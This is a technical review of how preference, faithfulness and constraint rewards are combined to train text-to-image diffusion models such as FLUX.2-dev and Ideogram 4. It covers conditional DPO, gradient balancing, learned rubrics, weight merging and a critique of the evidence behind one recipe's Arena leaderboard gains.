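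In Jang and colleagues' derivation, the fully trained model behaves as if its reward were the sum of wᵢγᵢrᵢ over all the qualities. If the user asks for a win on every quality, every γᵢ is 1 and this is an ordinary weighted sum, which trades the qualities off at a fixed rate. The method may still learn each quality better from conflicting pairs, and the user can change the balance after training by asking for a tie on some quality.

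The table compares methods that train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same set of about 180,000 pairs, or a subset of it. The figures are win rates over the original model, and the average covers six automatic scorers.

| Method | Aesthetics | CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 62.6% | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| DPO on pairs without conflicts | 84.1% | 62.8% | 78.7% |
| Conditional DPO, human label only | 79.8% | 46.8% | 73.5% |
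| Conditional DPO, all five outcomes | 91.8% | 57.6% | 81.1% |

With only the human label, the conditional model still achieved almost half of the 14.4-point gain over ordinary DPO, so that part must come from the new architecture and sampling method. Simply discarding conflicting pairs gave an average within 2.4 points of the full method and a better match to the prompt. On PartiPrompts, another prompt set, the full method's CLIP win rate was 50.7%, so it improved how images looked without making them measurably more faithful to the prompt.

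The conditional method had its strongest result when trained only on conflicting pairs, averaging 77.0% compared with 59.0% for ordinary DPO. The model could also shift its balance during generation. Asking for a tie on aesthetics during the first 25 denoising steps and a win during the last 25 raised the CLIP win rate to 59.6%, with aesthetics at 90.6%.

None of the main baselines picks each pair's winner by a tuned weighted sum of the same scores, so the comparison doesn't test whether the vector beats a good set of weights. All six judges are also automatic.

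Two other DPO methods combine the scores before training. CaPO converts each score into an expected win rate against images from the original model, which puts the scores on a common scale, and then picks training pairs using Pareto fronts. BalancedDPO labels the better image in each pair by majority vote among the scorers. The vote ignores the size of each score difference, so a scorer with a larger scale gets no extra influence. But with two preference models and one checklist, the preference models determine the label whenever they agree.

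### Balancing gradients and adapting weights

A training program can compute a separate gradient for each reward and combine the gradients instead of the scores. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes three standard methods. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other. MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which improves every reward if any direction does. CAGrad stays near the plain average but picks the direction that most helps the reward that improves least.

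A network with only two weights can illustrate the difference. Suppose the preference reward rises fastest in the direction (3, 0) and the faithfulness reward in the direction (−1, 1). The table shows how fast each reward would change along the combined direction.

| Method | Combined direction | Preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1, 0.5) | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| PCGrad | (0.75, 1.25) | +2.25 | +0.5 |
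| PCGrad with faithfulness given priority | (0.25, 1.25) | +0.75 | +1.0 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | +0.53 | +0.53 |

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives the main task priority. It leaves that task's gradient unchanged and removes only the conflicting part of secondary gradients, such as those for smooth movement. In image training, faithfulness could be the main task. Each reward would then need its own backward pass through the generator, whereas Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT need one for the combined advantage.

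The versions tested on images run during generation and do not change the generator's weights. *CARINOX* (2025) optimises the starting noise of a one-step generator and clips the gradients so that no single reward dominates. *RewardFlow* (2026) changes the reward weights for each prompt and at each sampling step. For example, it lowers the weights of the region and object rewards for an edit that mostly removes things.

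*What to Edit Next* (2026) adapts reward weights during GRPO training, but its policy is a language model that suggests image edits. It normalises five rewards separately within groups of eight, and adjusts the length and diversity weights after each batch according to preset targets. The diversity weight depends on how many sets of suggestions fall below a minimum diversity, so it works much like a multiplier. This suggests a self-adjusting weight can be combined with GDPO-style normalisation.

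### Tests with a preference model and a checklist

None of these image experiments combines a preference model with a prompt-specific checklist. Ba et al. and Jang et al. used general-purpose scorers for preference or overall match to the prompt. Khalafi et al. used preference and aesthetic scores, plus the penalties for saturation and contrast. Fan et al. came closest with a text reward that checks each image against the exact words requested, but that covers only one kind of request. Constraints and Pareto selection also seem rare in this field, since neither is among the seven classes of methods in Liu et al.'s survey of more than 200 Flow-GRPO papers.

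A floor on faithfulness and conditional DPO would be easier to adapt to a checklist than Pareto-guided transport. The floor needs only the average checklist score, which the October recipe already computes, and one extra line of code to update the multiplier. Conditional DPO needs only a label for which image in each pair passed more questions, so the judge could score the whole dataset once before training. Pareto-guided transport needs a gradient from every reward, and a yes/no answer doesn't provide one. The judge's probability of answering "yes" would provide one, but training would then have to backpropagate through a 27-billion-parameter model for about 18 questions per image.

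## Combining the signals outside the reward sum

Most of the methods so far score each image on two rewards and then apply a rule to the scores. A designer can avoid needing such a rule by using a single judge that considers the preference and rubric criteria together, or by training a separate generator on each reward and averaging the generators' weights.

### Learning a rubric from votes

VisionReward, a reward model from 2024, is an early example of a single judge. A vision-language model answers a fixed list of yes/no questions about an image, and the reward is a weighted sum of the answers. The weights come from human preferences.

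Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn the questions from votes as well. They start with 256 pairs of images, each with a human vote, and repeat the following loop for ten rounds:

1. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred the winning image in each pair and turns its explanations into general rules.
2. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks every image against every rule. An image's score on a rule is the probability that the model gives to "yes".
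3. A logistic regression finds the rule weights that best predict the votes.
4. The program keeps up to 20 rules with the largest positive weights and tests them on a separate set of votes.
5. It picks 16 pairs that these rules rank wrongly. Gemini works out what the rules missed and writes new ones for the next round.

The final rubric is the set of rules that did best on the separate votes. To state the regression, let zᵢ be 1 if people preferred the first image in pair i and −1 if they preferred the second. Let dᵢⱼ be the first image's score on rule j minus the second image's score. The regression chooses the weights wⱼ that minimise

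λ·Σⱼ |wⱼ| − Σᵢ log sigmoid( zᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼdᵢⱼ )

The first part penalises large weights, and the second is the Bradley–Terry loss used to train preference models (the published formula omits its minus sign). Because of the penalty, a rule's weight stays at exactly zero unless increasing it would reduce the Bradley–Terry loss by more than λ per unit of weight, so most redundant or uninformative rules drop out.

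With these rules, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people on 62.5% of 1,000 pairs from MMRB2. When it compared the two images directly without rules, it scored 59.4%, the same as HPSv3, which was trained on over a million comparisons. The 3.1-point lead is about as large as the sampling error. The rules made little or no difference with a better judge. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.8% without them and 70.8% or 71.4% with them, depending on which votes the rules came from. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 scored much higher, 74.0% against 63.9%.

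The regression accounts for only part of the improvement. A plain average over a list of rules reached 59.1%. Learning positive weights added 1.0 point, repeated rounds with hard pairs added 1.2, and choosing more varied starting pairs added another 1.2.

Kao and colleagues then trained SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO, using the weighted sum of rule scores as the only reward. The table shows scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, each with short and long prompts. All three rewards come from HPSv3's votes.

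| Reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Rules with equal weights | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Rules with learned weights | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Both sets of rules beat HPSv3 throughout, and the learned set was better by 0.6 to 2.5 points. In a human study, 30 annotators chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the learned-rule model's image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. No experiment combined HPSv3 with a checklist, so the results don't show whether one learned rubric can replace two separate rewards.

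The rule weights themselves give some reason for doubt. In the set learned from HPSv3's votes, a rule with a weight of 0.76 favours composition and atmosphere over literal accuracy, such as object counts, when the image looks much better. The rule that an image must include all the primary subjects has a weight of 0.10. Suppose one image scores 0.9 on the first rule and 0.2 on the second, while another image scores 0.5 and 0.95. The two rules add 0.70 to the first image's reward and 0.48 to the other's, so the image with missing subjects gets more reward from them.

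Several rules overlap, so the 0.10 on its own exaggerates the problem. But the four rules that only check for the requested content have a combined weight of 1.40 out of 10.75, less than the single rule about lighting and colour (1.52). Votes carry a weak signal about faithfulness, and so does a rubric fitted to them. A designer can still read and change these weights, which is impossible with HPSv3's single score.

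### A judge that only picks the winner

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, go further and reduce the reward to a choice between two images. Before training, a vision-language model looks at as few as 100 labelled pairs and writes criteria that explain why the better image won. A separate call checks whether the criteria lead to the right choice, and the model revises those that fail. A language model then condenses the surviving criteria into one rubric.

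The paper describes these criteria as specific to each prompt, but in training the judge applies the same condensed rubric to every prompt. The published example for text-to-image generation has ten themes, including lighting, texture, anatomy and legible text. None covers whether the image contains the requested objects, although the judge also receives the prompt and can take this into account.

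During training, the policy makes two images per prompt and the judge has to pick one. The winner gets an advantage of 1 and the loser −0.1. The table shows the results for FLUX.1-dev with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. GenEval scores run from 0 to 1 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Reward | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF | UniGenBench++, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.66 | 83.84 | 71.09 | 60.97 |
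| Judge without a rubric | 0.77 | 85.02 | 75.69 | 64.76 |
| Judge with the rubric | 0.80 | 85.76 | 76.85 | 65.89 |

Most of the gain comes from the judge. Without a rubric, the judge produced 0.11 of the 0.14 improvement on GenEval and between 61% and 80% of the improvement on the other three benchmarks. The rubric added a little on every benchmark, and did the same with two other judges. Still, Qwen3-VL-8B with a rubric (0.74 on GenEval) was a worse reward than Gemini without one.

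The judge's choice also depends heavily on the order of the images. On HPSv3's test pairs, Gemini with the rubric was right 92.2% of the time in the original order and 64.4% with the images swapped, so it chose the same position in both orders for at least 27.8% of the pairs. Adding labelled human examples to the instructions cut the gap from 27.8 points to 8.9. As described, the training procedure uses one judgement per pair, so many rewards may have depended on the order. If the order is random, this adds noise rather than a consistent bias, but each noisy verdict still produces a full-strength reward because the judge can't declare a tie.

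### What a single verdict hides

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* argues that a joint verdict is better than separate scores because the judge can consider how the criteria interact. This is an advantage over a weighted sum. A missing background tree may hardly matter in a landscape, while a missing letter ruins a logo, and a judge can treat these errors differently without anyone setting a weight.

The drawback is that nobody can see or control the tradeoff. Like a human vote, the verdict doesn't record why an image won. The winner also gets an advantage of 1, whether it was slightly or far better.

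Many of the methods described earlier, including vetoes and faithfulness floors, need two separate scores. If the judge gives a single verdict, the designer can only rewrite the judge's instructions and hope its choices change as intended. A decline in faithfulness, like the one in the preference-only runs, is also harder to notice.

*RubricRM* (2026) is a compromise between summing scores and keeping them separate. For each prompt, its judge writes a set of criteria with weights that add up to 1, scores both images on each criterion, and prefers the image with the higher weighted sum. The individual scores remain available, so a training program could still apply a gate or a veto to them.

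### Averaging models instead of rewards

The other approach combines the signals after training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one pretrained model, train a separate copy on each reward, and average the copies' weights. For two copies with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the merged model is

θ = λ·θ₁ + (1 − λ)·θ₂

The designer can choose λ after training by testing a few values. Testing different weights in a reward sum would take a new training run for each one.

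Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one, because a neural network is not linear in its weights. Rame and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that the merged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the two models' scores. This tends to hold when both models start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Close to that model, the network is roughly linear in its weights, so averaging the weights is similar to averaging the predictions.

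A simple case shows how merging relates to a reward sum. Suppose each reward falls with the squared distance from its own ideal weights:

r₁ = −‖θ − θ₁‖² and r₂ = −‖θ − θ₂‖²

The sum r₁ + r₂ is highest at (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, the average of the two separately trained models. Multiplying r₁ by 10 moves this maximum to (10θ₁ + θ₂)/11 but doesn't change θ₁, θ₂ or their average. Merging therefore removes the need to put the rewards on the same scale. The tradeoff between them remains, because in this example a suitably weighted sum would produce the same model. In practice, if one run moves its weights much further than the other, it also dominates the average.

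Rame and colleagues tested merging on a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two reward models. For each reward, they discarded the worse half of 10,000 generated images and fine-tuned a copy of the model on the rest, giving better images more weight. The merged models had a better Pareto front than a model trained on both rewards together. Moving 10% or 20% of the way from one fine-tuned model to the other even improved the score on the first model's own reward. But both rewards measured aesthetics, so they probably conflict less than rewards for beauty and faithfulness do.

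Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, come closer to combining preference and rubric rewards. They trained separate adapters for SD3.5-M on PickScore, GenEval and text accuracy. They argue that merging the adapters once doesn't reach the best result, so they train each one briefly, merge them, and start the next round from the merged model. After four rounds, GenEval had risen by 36.1%, text accuracy by 55.7% and PickScore by 4.6%. An adapter trained only on PickScore raised that score by 7.2%, so the merged model kept about two thirds of that gain. According to their analysis, repeated merging moves the model towards the maximum of the average reward, so this method also produces a fixed tradeoff between the rewards.

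### The October merge

Ban and colleagues merge two models at the end of their recipe, but neither is a specialist. They are the runs without and with the veto, which otherwise used the same rewards. The merge averages the changes that the two adapters make to each weight matrix:

ΔW = ½·ΔW₁ + ½·ΔW₂

Each change has the form ΔW = (α/r)·BA, where r is the adapter's rank and α is a constant. The average of two such products generally doesn't fit into an adapter of the same rank. With the Arena reward model, the team therefore stacked the two A matrices on top of each other and put the two B matrices side by side:

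A = [A₁; A₂] and B = [½B₁, ½B₂]

Multiplying these gives BA = ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂, which is the exact average. The rank doubles from 64 to 128, and α doubles from 128 to 256 so that α/r stays the same.

Averaging the A and B matrices separately is simpler and keeps the rank at 64, but it gives a different result:

½(B₁ + B₂)·½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

The two middle terms mix matrices that were never trained together. In an extreme case, B₂ = −B₁ and A₂ = −A₁. Both adapters then make the same change to the model, but the averaged matrices are zero, so the change disappears. The team used this simpler formula for the PickScore models, where it worked well, perhaps because the two runs began with similar matrices.

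The table gives win rates against the untrained FLUX.2-dev. The last row is a control that merges two checkpoints from the vetoed run alone, taken after 60 and 90 updates. The last column uses the 791 public MMRB2 prompts.

| Model | Gemini, Arena reward | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena reward | GPT-5.4, PickScore | Public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the veto | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.611 | 0.563 |
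| With the veto | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 | 0.563 |
| Merge of the two | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 | 0.601 |
| Merge within the vetoed run | 0.644 | 0.561 | 0.547 | 0.568 | 0.559 |

The merged model beat both of its parents in every column, with gains over the better parent ranging from a negligible 0.005 to 0.045. A smaller experiment with 1,000 training prompts and PickScore had the same outcome. Under Gemini, the parents scored 0.566 and 0.584, and the merged model scored 0.615. Merging seems to help, and the merged model takes no longer to generate an image than either parent because its adapter can be added to the original weights.

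### Different recipes or just different runs

Ban and colleagues attribute the gain to the different reward recipes, which they say gave the models complementary strengths. On the 1,000 validation prompts, the model without the veto had 204 clear losses and the model with it had 234, with 92 prompts in common. That overlap is about twice the 48 expected if the losses were independent, so some prompts were hard for both models, but each model also had many losses that the other did not share.

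The merged model had a win rate of 0.560 on the 112 prompts that only the unvetoed model had clearly lost, and 0.397 on the 142 that only the vetoed model had clearly lost. By definition, the other parent had no clear losses on each set, so its win rate there was at least 0.5. The merged model therefore did worse than the unvetoed parent on the second set. Its win rate was 0.304 on the 92 prompts that both parents had lost, but almost any new model would win some prompts that were selected because earlier models had lost them.

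The control provides more direct evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on the preference reward. With the Arena reward, the two merges scored 0.660 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.683) and 0.644 (0.618 to 0.668) under Gemini, and the intervals mostly overlap. The comparison also changes the merging method, because the merge of two runs used the exact formula and the control averaged the A and B matrices separately.

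With PickScore, merging the two runs clearly worked better than merging two checkpoints from one of them. The merge of the two runs scored 0.626, with an interval of 0.600 to 0.651, while the control scored 0.561. Both merges used the simpler formula, so the formula can't explain the difference.

However, this doesn't show that the recipes were responsible. Two checkpoints from the same run share their first 60 updates and probably many of the same faults, so averaging them can't remove much. Two separate runs with different random seeds would differ even if their rewards were identical. Earlier work on "model soups" improved accuracy by averaging models fine-tuned separately for the same task. The comparison lacks a control that merges two independent runs of one recipe. If that merge also scored about 0.626 with PickScore, the veto would have contributed little beyond a second training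 run.

Averaging may also help by making the total change smaller. If two adapters change the weights by equal amounts in unrelated directions, their average is about 71% as large as either change. Part of the gain could come from undoing some overtraining. A designer could test this with little compute by scaling down a single adapter. Ban and colleagues report neither test.

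## How well the full recipe works, and what its tests leave unproven

Arena voters clearly preferred FLUX.2-dev after training with the October recipe, and its score rose by 69 points. It is much less certain how much of that gain comes from the way the recipe combines its rewards, because no experiment compares that method with a plain sum of the same rewards.

### The objective in full

The training program scores each image for preference, faithfulness and constraint. It normalises each score over the whole batch, which gives z_pref, z_faith and z_constr, and then computes

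R = z_pref − v·max(z_pref, 0) + z_faith + g·z_constr

Here v is the veto and g is the intent gate, each 0 or 1. DiffusionNFT then trains on the group advantages computed from R, with a weak drift penalty (coefficient 0.0001 for FLUX.2-dev).

This is still a sum with every weight equal to 1, and the gate and the veto only change what enters it. The table shows what happens to an image with normalised scores of 1.4 for preference, 0.3 for faithfulness and −0.6 for the constraint.

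| Case | Preference | Faithfulness | Constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, no fault | 1.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| Strict prompt, garbled text | 0 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Open prompt, no fault | 1.4 | 0.3 | not counted | 1.7 |
| Open prompt, garbled text | 0 | 0.3 | not counted | 0.3 |

When no detector fires, a gain of one standard deviation in preference still offsets a loss of one in faithfulness. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, a beautiful picture of three can therefore outscore a plain picture of four. Ban and colleagues say that equal weights worked consistently with both preference models and both generators, but their tables include no run with other weights.

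### What each addition contributed

The October paper gives four win rates for each version of FLUX.2-dev, from two judges and two preference rewards. Averaging the four gives a rough idea of what each part of the recipe added.

| Version | Average win rate over the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.476 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.565 |
| With the gated constraint reward | 0.599 |
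| With the veto as well | 0.589 |
| Merge of the last two | 0.620 |

The final model scores 14 points higher than the preference-only model. Adding the faithfulness checklist, which needs no gate, veto or merge, accounts for 9 of those points. On this evidence, choosing a second reward with different weaknesses mattered more than any later refinement.

The gated constraint reward raised scores by 3 points on average, but almost all of that gain came with the Arena reward model when Gemini was the judge and with PickScore when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

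### Votes on the Arena leaderboard

The team entered three trained models in the public leaderboard. The table's fifth column converts each gain into the share of votes the trained model should win against the untrained one. The last two columns show the judges' win rates for the versions trained with the Arena reward model, presumably the ones the team entered.

| Model | Before | After | Gain | Implied share of votes | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
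|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, without the veto | 1132.8 | 1190.3 | 57.5 | 58% | 64% | 56% |
| FLUX.2-dev, merged | 1132.8 | 1202.1 | 69.3 | 60% | 66% | 57% |
| Ideogram 4, without the veto | 1204.0 | 1223.5 | 19.5 | 53% | 55% | 62% |

The untrained FLUX.2-dev's score has a margin of error of 14 points. If the trained models' margins are similar, the margin of error for the difference between two scores is about 20 points. Both FLUX.2-dev gains are far larger than that, but the merged model's 11.8-point lead over the unmerged one is within it.

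The result for Ideogram 4 is less certain. Arena (2026) listed the untrained model at 1204, plus or minus 10, on 3 June, after 3,193 votes. If the trained version's score had a similar margin, the 19.5-point gain would be uncertain by about 14 points either way.

The trained Ideogram 4 had the highest score of any open model on 4 September. The best proprietary models were still well ahead. The leader in June, an OpenAI model, scored 1384, which would correspond to winning about 72% of votes against the trained Ideogram 4. Scores change as new models join, so this comparison across three months is approximate.

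### A second generator

Ideogram 4 has a different architecture from FLUX.2-dev and is smaller, with 9.3 billion parameters compared with 32 billion. Training it with the recipe exposed a new problem: reinforcement learning could badly damage its ability to render text. Ban and colleagues therefore added a fourth reward to all their Ideogram runs, including the ones labelled "preference only".

For this reward, a vision-language model transcribes all the text in the image without seeing the prompt. Each piece of text that the prompt requested then scores

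0.5·exact + 0.3·partial + 0.2·recall

Here "exact" is 1 if the text appears letter for letter, "partial" measures how similar the spelling is, and "recall" is the share of requested words that appear. If a prompt asks for a sign that reads "OPEN LATE" and the image shows "OPEN LATTE", the exact score is 0, the partial score is about 0.95 and the recall is 0.5, so the total is about 0.38. The reward is the average over all requested pieces of text, and it doesn't apply to prompts that request none. It has a weight of 1 in the sum.

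| Rewards, besides text | Gemini, Arena reward | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena reward | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.266 | 0.334 | 0.285 | 0.403 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.401 | 0.524 | 0.579 | 0.451 |
| With the gated constraint reward | 0.553 | 0.537 | 0.623 | 0.525 |

The three versions rank in the same order in every column, which is good evidence that the ingredients are useful beyond one generator. Preference-only training did far more harm here than on FLUX.2-dev. Adding the checklist again brought the largest average gain, about 17 points, and the gated constraint reward added another 7.

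The constraint reward, which the paper calls the key step that takes the model past parity, was needed to pass parity in only two of the four columns. In the other two, preference and faithfulness were already enough. Results also differed sharply between judges for the version trained on faithfulness and the Arena reward model. It won 40% of its comparisons under Gemini and 58% under GPT-5.4, so training made the generator clearly worse by Gemini's judgments and clearly better by GPT-5.4's.

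### Other prompts, and fewer of them

The 1,000 validation prompts come from the same filtered pool as the training prompts. The 791 public MMRB2 prompts come from a separate source, so they are a better test of whether the gains carry over to new prompts.

On those prompts, the merged FLUX.2-dev won 60.1% of comparisons with the untrained generator, the unmerged one won 56.3%, and the preference-only model won 52.7%. The unmerged model therefore led the preference-only model by 3.6 points, compared with 13.5 points on the Arena prompts under the same judge. Ban and colleagues suggest that the public prompts are simpler and demand less faithfulness. If so, the checklist is most useful for long, detailed requests.

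The team also released a set of 1,000 training prompts, Arena-T2I-Training, and repeated the recipe on it with the public PickScore. The table compares the results with those from the full set of 10,000 prompts.

| Version | Gemini, 10,000 prompts | Gemini, 1,000 prompts | GPT-5.4, 10,000 prompts | GPT-5.4, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the veto | 0.581 | 0.566 | 0.611 | 0.555 |
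| With the veto | 0.571 | 0.584 | 0.585 | 0.510 |
| Merged | 0.626 | 0.615 | 0.623 | 0.604 |

With a tenth of the prompts, the merged model lost only 1 or 2 points, while its two parents lost 6 and 8 points under GPT-5.4. The actual difference in training data is less than tenfold, because a run of 150 updates with 48 prompts each uses only 7,200 prompts. That is not enough to go through the larger set once, but it repeats each prompt in the smaller set about seven times.

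Prompt quality may matter more than quantity. In an early comparison, a run on 100,000 unfiltered prompts scored 3.6 points lower than one on the 10,000 filtered prompts. The filter removes very short prompts, requests to edit an existing image, and prompts that depend on obscure names.

### What people said in June

The June paper tested a simpler recipe, PickScore plus the faithfulness checklist, on SD3.5-M. People preferred the resulting model in 64.1% of 1,899 votes, but that figure pools comparisons with six other models of very different strength.

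| Opponent | Votes | Human win rate | Gemini's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageReward | 223 | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Trained on four summed preference rewards | 242 | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on selected images | 211 | 64.9% | 74.2% |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 189 | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| Trained on PickScore | 274 | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| Untrained SD3.5-M | 760 | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Without the ImageReward model, which produced visibly bad images, the total falls to 60.0%. The lead over the untrained generator, the most important opponent, is modest, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 59%. Ban and colleagues collected most of the votes in that comparison in a follow-up, because the first round had been close to even. The lead over PickScore alone is barely outside sampling error.

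The fine-tuned comparison model used the same two signals differently. In each of three rounds, the generator made eight images per prompt. The program discarded any image below the median on either signal, kept the most faithful of the rest, and fine-tuned the generator on the images it kept. Reinforcement learning on the sum of the signals did better, but the two methods differ in much more than how they combine the signals.

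The combined-reward model's win rate was higher when Gemini judged than when people did in five of the six comparisons. In the Arena results, the implied share of human votes is also below Gemini's win rate in all three rows. People may still have seen as large an improvement, because individual voters are inconsistent, which pulls any win rate towards one half. But the gap suggests that Gemini's win rates indicate the direction of the gain rather than its size, which is probably smaller among real users.

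### Baselines that don't isolate averaging

The worst result on FLUX.2-dev in the October paper came from training on a weighted sum of rewards, using the multi-reward recipe published with DiffusionNFT. The trained generator won 29.0% of comparisons with its untrained version when Gemini was the judge, and 39.6% when GPT-5.4 was. Almost everything else about that run also differed from the others, so the result isn't strong evidence against averaging rewards.

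Its 150 updates fall into five phases of 30. The first, third and fifth use PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score on the Arena prompts. The second adds a GenEval reward on GenEval's simple prompts, and the fourth adds a text reward on prompts about text. No phase uses a checklist written for the user's prompt. The poor result could come from HPSv2, the simple prompts, switching between tasks or the summing, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

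The October paper does not include the most direct test, which would sum the same three rewards without normalising them, with and without the gate and the veto, at several weights. The nearest comparison is the June test of raw against normalised sums, which was almost a tie overall. Batch normalisation also makes the October recipe close to a raw sum already, so a raw sum with well-chosen weights would probably do about as well, although finding those weights might take several runs.

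The abstract's claim that a naive weighted average trains badly therefore rests on other evidence, mainly the runs that added the detectors as a reward and those that applied the constraint reward to every prompt. Those runs show that adding an unsuitable reward at full weight can do harm, but not that averaging a preference reward and a faithfulness checklist does.

### Single runs, chosen checkpoints and model judges

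Each version in the October paper comes from one training run, as Ban and colleagues acknowledge. The published 95% intervals describe only how much a win rate would change with different evaluation prompts. Retraining with another random seed might change it by more, but nobody has measured how much. The June paper reports standard deviations below 1.2 points across three seeds, but those seeds only changed the images that the same trained models generated.

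Every run saved five checkpoints, and the paper reports the one that did best on the validation prompts. If all five were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, the best would appear about 1.5 points better than it was. The actual bias is probably smaller because the checkpoints share prompts. It also affects every version, so it matters more for the absolute win rates than for comparisons between versions.

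Gemini models are used in both training and evaluation. They filter the prompts, write the checklist questions and label the user's intent. During evaluation, Gemini 3.5 Flash expands each prompt before it goes to either generator, then judges the images against the original wording. Training could therefore teach the policy to meet Gemini's particular standard for a faithful image. Judging with GPT-5.4 provides a partial check and shows no clear sign of such a bias. Compared with Gemini's scores, GPT-5.4's showed a smaller gain for the unmerged FLUX.2-dev trained with the Arena reward model, but a larger one for the version trained with PickScore.

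### Arena's three roles

Human votes avoid the problems with model judges, but they come from Arena, which employs several of the paper's authors, supplied the training prompts and more than 5 million training votes, and runs the leaderboard. Voters can't see which model they are voting for, and nothing suggests that the votes are unfair. But the preference model learned the taste of the same public that later judged the images. The 69-point gain is therefore good evidence that the recipe pleases Arena's users, but weaker evidence about other groups, such as professional designers or people who look at an image for longer than voters do.

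An overall score also doesn't show where a model improved. Arena analysed more than 4 million prompts, decided that one global ranking no longer gave a full picture, and introduced rankings by category. It also warned that vague or malformed prompts add noise to the results.

A replication by a group without ties to Arena would help most, but none seems to have appeared yet. The released prompts and PickScore make one possible, though it would require a run on 32 GPUs. Such a replication would test the recipe but not the Arena reward model, which the released version doesn't use.

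*Strong Reward Only*, which proposes Pareto-guided transport much as Ba and colleagues do, finds that optimising several rewards doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking, and that the outcome depends heavily on how reliable each reward model is. The October results are consistent with this, since the first FLUX.2-dev model learned to produce garbled text while training on three rewards at once.

### Production models

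Companies that sell image generators seldom explain how they combine rewards. One of the fuller accounts appeared in June 2026, when Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, described the training of a generator from the company Krea. Its reinforcement-learning stage uses four rewards:

- a Bradley–Terry model of general aesthetics, which is the main driver;
- a rubric written for each prompt;
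- a reward for rendering text;
- a model trained to detect structural faults such as extra fingers.

These rewards are close to the October list, and an independent team chose them several months earlier. The fault detector also addresses a familiar problem. With only aesthetics and prompt following as rewards, the policy learned to make images that looked plausible at first glance but had malformed limbs or distorted text, which general-purpose judges often missed. The Krea team trained a dedicated model to detect these faults, whereas Ban and colleagues asked a general model extra questions. The report doesn't give the weights or the formula that combines the four rewards, and it includes no ablation of them, so it supports the choice of rewards more than any particular way of combining them.

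It gives more detail on a second system, a language model that expands short prompts before the generator sees them. The team trained this model with GDPO, using rewards for image quality and faithfulness to the original request. Safety and constraint checks gate the whole reward. Lee and colleagues chose gates because these checks give only a sparse signal. Gating also avoids the problem with added detector rewards, where normalisation magnifies rarer faults more.

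The prompt expander also needed a reward for variety among the images in a group. Without enough weight on this reward, the model settled into a single safe style that scored well. The team tried gradually reducing the weight during training, but variety collapsed once the weight became too small, so they kept the reward active throughout. The October win rates compare one image per prompt from each model, so they could not reveal a similar loss of variety in FLUX.2-dev or Ideogram 4.
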